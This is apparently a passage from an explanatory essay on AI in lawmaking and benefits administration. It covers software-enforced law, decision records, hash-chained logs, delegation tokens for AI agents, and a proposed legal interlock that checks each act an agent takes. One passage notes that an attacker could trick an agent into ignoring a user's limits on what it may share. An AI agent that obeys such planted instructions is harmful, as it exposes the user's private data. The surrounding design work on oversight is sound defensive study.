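Morse's main example is software that records working hours. Suppose it does not count two 15-minute breaks a day that employees work through. At $10 an hour and 200 days a year, each employee loses $1,000 a year. If this affects 10 million people, the total is $10 billion a year. At present, employees or the government would have to bring claims against particular employers, who would probably never pay more than a fraction of it. In Morse's thought experiment, the government would prove the error once and charge the software company for the losses of all 10 million employees. The company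 would raise its prices to cover the risk, so software that broke the law would become more expensive.

This would catch far more violations than inspectors do, without requiring regulators to understand the code. But a company that could owe $10 billion has a strong reason to ask the regulator beforehand what it will accept. In a blog post also called *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, Morse predicts that the two would negotiate over the content of the law. The law could tilt towards the industry if the companies gained influence over the regulator, or towards the government if they adopted whatever reading the regulator preferred, which Morse calls reverse capture.

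Either case would leave "little space for an individual user to complain". The software company would control the dispute, including any settlement, and the result could prevent users from raising the same issue again. Morse illustrates the danger with the example of Edith Windsor, whose wife died when federal law did not recognise their marriage. Windsor claimed the tax exemption for a surviving spouse, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. If the tax authority and a software company had agreed on how to treat such marriages, she might never have been able to bring the case.

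Morse does not claim that this system exists, though parts of it are familiar. Intuit, the tax software company, sells a service that responds to the US tax authority for customers. People who prepare their own tax returns would remain outside the system. Regulators already negotiate with industries, but outsiders can read a formal regulation and have a chance to comment on it, and they may be unable to do either with an understanding about how a program should behave. Morse therefore wants people to keep a way of challenging the interpretation of the law built into the software, even when the government has endorsed it.

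### Finding conflicts and predicting consequences

The best argument for using AI in lawmaking is that people already do parts of the job badly. The UAE's Cabinet secretariat points to a growing number of regulations that duplicate or overlap. Software can compare a new bill with every existing law, which no legislator can do. The team that coded the British Nationality Act noticed by accident that an abandoned child could lose citizenship if the parents later turned up. When Australia changed "must" to "may" in its law on cancelling unemployment payments, a system that linked statutes to agencies' software might have flagged that automatic cancellation would become unlawful.

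Finding a conflict between laws is different from resolving it. If one law gives students a benefit and another excludes anyone who works more than 15 hours a week, software can report that students who work more than that fall under both. Whether they should get the benefit is a political question. Reporting the conflict leaves that question to legislators, whereas a finished draft already contains an answer, perhaps in a subordinate clause that is easy to miss. A gap in the law may also be deliberate, left because the parties could agree on everything except that point.

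Predictions have the same limit. With a good model, Fresno's council might have predicted how much water its meter-based fines would save and how many households would have to pay them. The council would still have had to decide whether saving the water justified the fines, but it would have done so with better information and before residents started calling.

These benefits are greatest when the software shows legislators problems and alternatives rather than a single text, because people who review a machine's work tend to accept it by default.

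### Whether a vote or a signature is enough

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Supporters of AI drafting can argue that this did not matter because the ordinance's effect was plain, any council member could have objected, and voters knew whom to blame if they disliked it.

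Legislators have long voted for bills they did not write and had not read. Courts do not normally strike down a statute for that reason, so a vote gives an AI-drafted statute legal authority. A US regulation needs more than an official's signature, because a court reviewing it will also ask whether the agency reasoned its way to the rule.

Legislators have been able to pass bills they haven't read partly because other people had read them carefully. A drafter had thought about each clause, a committee could question the officials behind the bill, and opponents had time to look for traps. Fast drafting weakens this protection. At 20 minutes each, one employee could produce 24 draft rules in a working day. If a lawyer needs two weeks to check each rule against the existing law and the evidence, checking that day's output would take one lawyer about a year. Zerzan described his department's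 approach as "flooding the zone". An official who has to sign that many rules can take responsibility for them without knowing what most of them do.

Legislators could not review the text of micro-directives, because the software would produce new commands every second. They could still vote on the settings behind the commands, such as the value of a life, the information about drivers that the software may use and the acceptable chance of ice. They could also require tests on sample journeys and publish the speeds that different drivers received. If they voted only on the goal, whoever configured the system would make these choices.

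AI can also help people read bills. An opposition party could run its own model over a long bill and ask for every place where a number replaces a word or a duty moves from one person to another. That might have caught the difference between 183 and 250 days. But a parliament has limited time for debate, so a list of 500 such changes would need sorting. If the government's software ranked them, it would strongly influence which ones members discussed, so each party would need to be able to make its own list.

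## Recording who decided and on what authority

When Australia's Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel unemployment payments, the software had no step where they could use it. An agency can instead build software that identifies which steps a person must take, checks that the right person is taking them, and records what that person decided, without deciding any question of judgment itself.

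### A claim from start to finish

Suppose that section 14 of an Income Support Act pays a benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. The woman who lives rent-free with her sister claims it on 12 October 2026, and the system handles her claim in seven steps:

1. It identifies the power the agency is about to use and retrieves the version of the law that applies. If Parliament amends section 14 in November, the October wording may still govern her claim.
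2. It checks the official's authority. The Act gives the power to the Secretary, who heads the department and has delegated it to certain positions. The delegation must cover section 14 and be in force, and the official must hold one of those positions on the day.
3. It runs the fixed conditions, such as citizenship. If one fails, it sends the claim to an official, because the database may be wrong.
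4. It stops at "at risk of poverty" and shows the official the claimant's documents. It makes no recommendation, because people tend to follow one.
5. It records the official's finding and reasons.
6. It calculates the payment and sends the notice the official approved.
7. It logs any later correction, override or appeal as a new entry and leaves the original unchanged.

The first step is already practical in some countries. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that Australia's Federal Register of Legislation has a free interface that returns an Act as it stood on a given date. The paper also explains that a record needs two dates, one for when the provision applied to the events and one for the version in force when someone checked it, because the two can differ if Parliament changes the law retrospectively.

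### The decision record

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a test for such records. Someone with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes derives ten questions from those four uses, such as who decided, under which rule, and what the decision does not establish. The record below covers all ten.

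| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | Decision 118204, created 4 November 2026 at 3.42 p.m. |
| Claim | The claimant says she is entitled to the benefit. Received 12 October 2026. |
| Power | Section 14, Income Support Act: the Secretary must pay the benefit to a citizen who would be at risk of poverty without it. |
| Version of the law | As in force on 12 October 2026, checked on 4 November 2026. |
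| Decision-maker | R. Tully, assessment officer, position 40117. |
| Authority | Delegation 2026/3, signed by the Secretary on 2 July 2026, gives position 40117 the power to decide claims under section 14. Not revoked by 4 November. The staff register shows Tully in the position that day. |
| Fixed conditions | Citizen: yes (citizenship register). Aged 18 or over: yes (same register). Receives no other income benefit: correct (payments database). |
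| Why an official had to decide | The Act does not define "at risk of poverty". The claimant has free housing but may lose it. |
| Material considered | Claim form, eight payslips, bank statements, the sister's letter of 9 October, the agency's survey of local rents. |
| Software used | A language model summarised the bank statements and made no recommendation. Tully also opened the originals. |
| Reading of the law | Free housing counts only for as long as it is likely to last. This follows guideline 7, which allows exceptions. Tully considered making one and saw no reason to. |
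| Facts found | She earns $410 a week after tax and has $1,800 in savings. She can stay with her sister until the lease ends on 31 January 2027. A room nearby costs about $260 a week. |
| Judgment | She is at risk of poverty. |
| Reasons | From February she would have about $150 a week left after rent, and her savings would cover less than seven weeks' rent. Her sister has not offered housing after January. She pays no rent now, but less than three months of free housing does not remove the risk. |
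| Outcome | $170 a week from 12 October 2026 to 11 April 2027. The formula is $300 less half of weekly earnings above $150. |
| Not decided | Whether she will be at risk after 11 April, or qualifies for any other benefit. |
| Depends on | Her earnings and housing. She must report changes within 14 days. |
| Can it be repeated? | Software can repeat the fixed checks and the calculation. It cannot repeat the judgment, but another official can consider the same documents. |
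| Review | A different officer, on request within 28 days, then the tribunal. She can dispute the facts, the reading of the law, the judgment or Tully's authority. |
| Later events | 18 November: the claimant asks for a review because one payslip included a one-off payment. 25 November: L. Sorensen, position 40220, acting under the same delegation, finds that she earns $390 a week and raises the benefit to $180. |

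The record lists the reading of the law, the facts and the judgment separately because different people can correct each. If a court later held that officials must ignore free housing from relatives, the agency could search for every refusal that relied on guideline 7 and reopen it. If each file held only a single paragraph of reasons, staff would have to reread every paragraph to find those refusals.

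When a decision record is created also matters. US courts review an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. Brandes wrote a set of automatic checks for decision records, one of which flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Provenance is the history of where a piece of information came from. W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes it using three kinds of thing: entities such as documents, activities such as an assessment, and agents, meaning the people, organisations or software responsible. Named links connect them:

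```
finding       wasGeneratedBy      assessment
assessment    used                sister's letter
assessment    wasAssociatedWith   R. Tully
R. Tully      actedOnBehalfOf     the Secretary
summary       wasDerivedFrom      bank statements
```

If the sister's letter turned out to be forged, the agency could follow the links to every finding that relied on it. The agency can use PROV to record that Tully acted for the Secretary, but not to check whether the law allowed this.

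The agency can use hashes to make later changes to the log detectable. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from data. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash. A toy version would multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | 410 | 7 × 0 + 410 = 410 | 10 |
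| Weekly benefit | 170 | 7 × 10 + 170 = 240 | 40 |
| Weeks payable | 26 | 7 × 40 + 26 = 306 | 06 |

If someone secretly changes the earnings to 390, the three fingerprints become 90, 00 and 26, and an auditor who had noted the final 06 would see that something had changed. This toy version is easy to cheat because changing 410 to 510 leaves every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

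An agency that controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate everything after it, so it needs to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as an ombudsman. Even then, the chain will not show a decision that nobody entered.

A digital signature protects the delegation itself. The Secretary signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. But the signature remains valid even if the Secretary later withdraws the delegation. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design for payment systems by executives of the company ChainIT, treats a signed grant as permanent evidence that someone gave the authority. Each time somebody relies on that authority, the system checks whether it still holds.

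They also address cases where two managers approve a payment on screen but the bank later receives a file that doesn't match what they saw. In their design, each approval applies only to the fingerprint of one exact transaction. The benefits agency could do the same with Tully's notice, so that if software changed $170 to $17 after he approved it, the notice would not go out.

### Records about the system

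Even a perfect record of Tully's decision would not show why the system sent him the poverty question but decided the citizenship question itself. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that accountability requires records of the whole process, which they divide into commissioning the system, building any model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. They take this approach from English administrative law, which is mainly about process.

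They therefore want more than explanations of how a model works. A reviewer may learn more from the contract with the supplier, or from the reason somebody chose one measure of success over another. They also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual.

The choice of which questions go to a person is itself a decision, and it affects every claimant. It needs its own record:

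| | Citizenship | At risk of poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles it | Software, with an official checking every failure | An official |
| Reason | The register is nearly always right | The claimant's circumstances need weighing |
| Alternative rejected | An official checks every claim | Treat income under $600 a week after rent as proof of risk |
| Approved by | Head of benefits, on legal advice, 15 June 2026 | The same |
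| Lapses if | Parliament amends section 14 or the register's error rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Parliament amends section 14 |

In Australia, a row like the last one would have suspended automatic cancellation of unemployment payments until someone considered the new wording.

Britain has a similar public record, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), which reproduces a minister's speech from December 2024, the standard was by then mandatory for all government departments. One field covers risks and how the department reduces them. In another, the department explains how it knows that the tool was the right one, and whether it needed an algorithm at all.

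The government made the standard mandatory by policy so that it could keep revising the requirements, and opposed a bill that would have put similar duties into statute. The bill would also have required public notice when a system made or contributed to a decision. A department's entry under the standard describes a tool, so the claimant could learn from the entry that the benefits agency uses a language model, but not who decided her claim.

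The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Suppliers and users generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

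A log that meets these duties could still fall well short of a decision record. The Act requires the log to name the person who checked a result only for some biometric systems, and it does not require the official's reasons. Six months is also a short time to keep logs of benefits decisions, since the Robodebt scheme pursued people over jobs they had left years before. The Act's definition of AI probably excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, so it might not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

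### AI agents that act for someone

If the claimant asks an AI agent to fill in her form and it logs in with her password, the agency cannot tell which of them is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent presents an access token that identifies both the user and the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to let a calendar app read their flight bookings. One token identifies the claimant and a second identifies the agent. The claimant signs a third, which links the other two, limits what the agent may do and expires on a set date. The agency can check all three before it accepts the form.

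The limits on an agent's authority are difficult to specify. The claimant might tell her agent to send the agency her financial records but nothing about her health. South and colleagues consider such an instruction too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because the agent could misread it or an attacker could trick the agent into ignoring it. They suggest that a language model turn the instruction into a precise list of permitted files, which the user then approves. But if the list includes her bank statements, the agency may see her payments to a psychiatrist. She could have the agent ask her about each file, though people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

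This kind of delegation differs from the Secretary's. The claimant can let almost anyone help with her form. If Tully signed a token allowing an agent to decide claims, the token might pass every technical check, but the agency's system would still have to reject it because he has no power to delegate that decision.

A chain of agents also needs a complete record, since one agent may delegate part of a job to another. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the record of each action contains the full chain of delegation and the policy clauses that applied. An auditor can run the recorded facts through the same clauses and should get the same result. This method would work for the claimant's citizenship check, but not for Tully's judgment.

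### Checking each act against the law

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. A separate component, the legal interlock, would check each act that has legal consequences before the agent carried it out.

The interlock runs contract terms and legislation as code if somebody has coded them. The rest of the law stays in ordinary text, which a designated person or AI model evaluates. Code and text can cover the same duty without meaning the same thing. For example, the claimant's agent might have a general duty to act in her interests and a coded limit that stops it from agreeing to repay more than $50 of a debt each fortnight. An offer of $40 a fortnight is within the limit, but the evaluator could still decide that she cannot afford it and refer the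 offer to her.

After each check, the interlock allows the act, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to another system that has the missing information. It records the agent, the instrument and version it applied, the result, the time and a hash of what the agent sent. AULA could also learn from the responsible person's past answers, but only to become stricter. The learned part could deny or escalate an act but never allow one that the instruments forbid.

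AULA is still a proposal. Its developers are running simulations to compare the harm agents do with and without it, but have not yet published the results. The nearest evidence they cite is the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around a language model that advises the public sector. Its creators, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, tested it on four models, and it improved all of them across about 12,600 scored responses. Their recommendations cover only single-answer advice and exclude agents, which AULA is meant for.

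Other researchers want to build respect for law into the AI system itself. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey three approaches. A system can follow the law's content, much as a person would have to. It can use lawyers' methods of interpretation in situations its instructions do not cover. Or its designers can draw on legal ideas, such as the duties an agent owes to a principal, to make it trustworthy. They present legal alignment as a minimum standard that must be combined with other safety methods.

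The first approach could leave fewer acts for an interlock to stop, since a law-abiding agent would refuse to submit a forged payslip. An agent working for the benefits agency would also have to recognise that section 14 leaves the poverty question to an official. But someone still has to choose which country's law the system follows and whether it reads rules literally or by their purpose. That choice would determine how it treated an ambulance in the park, so it belongs in a design record too.

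The proposals and duties are at very different stages:

| Technique or duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| PROV, hash-chained logs and digital signatures | Established technology |
| Tokens that name both a user and an AI agent | Proposals that extend widely used protocols |
| Brandes's record format and checks | Built, and tested mainly on invented records |
| *Provable Authority* and the five-plane architecture | Published designs |
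| AULA | Published design, with simulation results to come |
| Legal alignment | A field of research |
| UK recording standard | Mandatory for departments by policy |
| EU logging duties for high-risk AI | Enacted but postponed |

### What the checks can miss

Software can usually establish that a delegation exists, but people may disagree about what it covers. Tully's delegation lets him decide claims under section 14. If he stops the benefit in March because the claimant has found a better job, a lawyer could argue that he is ending a payment rather than deciding a claim. The system should send that question to a lawyer and record the answer.

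A court may also reject an authorization that everyone who checked it had accepted. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, and the legislation allowed a junior minister to sign. But the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, and there was no evidence that he had. Software that checked only whether the signatory was allowed to sign would have approved the order. Software can also reject valid decisions if it requires a written delegation, because British officials often act lawfully in a minister's name without one.

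Tully's signature does not prove that he thought about the claim. He could have pasted in reasons from another file or had a language model write them. AULA has the same limit, as its developers concede. An approval goes on the record under the approver's name, but nothing prevents that person from giving it without thinking.

Brandes's tests show that a format can guarantee little. Brandes rewrote an invented record of a disputed dataset label so that the people who had disagreed appeared unanimous, and the rewritten record passed every automatic check. The format's own sample records also passed, although they gave the same generic route of appeal for five unrelated kinds of decision.

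Real records can be just as empty. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and many of these statements go into a public database. Brandes examined 25 of them, one per platform, using a language model to grade the answers and then checking the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form had a field for this. One platform had filled a required field with the French word for "empty".

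An auditor can catch some of this by comparing many records. If Tully gave identical reasons in 300 cases, or opened each file for only 20 seconds, someone should ask him about it. A second official could also decide a sample of the same claims without seeing his answers. To detect false records, the auditor needs evidence that Tully did not write, such as the sister's original letter.

An honest record can still contain mistakes, but it makes them easier to find. If Tully had written that $1,800 would pay the rent for six months, any reader could have divided it by the $260 rent and seen the error.

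### Privacy, cost and blame

The claimant's record contains her earnings, her savings and the end date of her sister's lease. A log that nobody can alter is a bad place for these details, because the agency may later have to correct or delete them. The agency can keep the documents elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log. But a weekly income is easy to guess, and anyone could hash every amount up to $2,000 and look for a match. To prevent this, the agency has to combine each item with a long, secret random number before hashing it.

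Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because police or intelligence agencies might want the data and reviewers can miss the important page among thousands. They suggest asking who will need an account of the decision and keeping what is relevant to that person. The claimant needs Tully's full reasons, while the public needs the design record and overall figures, such as how often reviews change a decision.

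If writing reasons adds ten minutes to each claim and an official costs $60 an hour, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would spend an extra $1 million. That is only 5 percent more if judging a claim already costs $200, but an agency with a backlog may prefer to spend the money on more decisions. It could require fuller reasons only when it refuses a claim, though this would give busy officials an incentive to approve.

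Record-keeping also changes how people work. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues altering records in bulk to meet their targets and changing them back after the audit. A hash-chained log would expose those alterations, but people might then enter false figures from the start.

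The claimant's record names Tully, a junior official. If the decision is wrong, it will be easy to show that he signed it, but much harder to show that his manager expected him to decide 25 claims a day. That leaves 18 minutes for each claim in a working day of seven and a half hours. The agency should therefore record the daily target and who set it, who wrote guideline 7, and who approved the software that summarised the bank statements.
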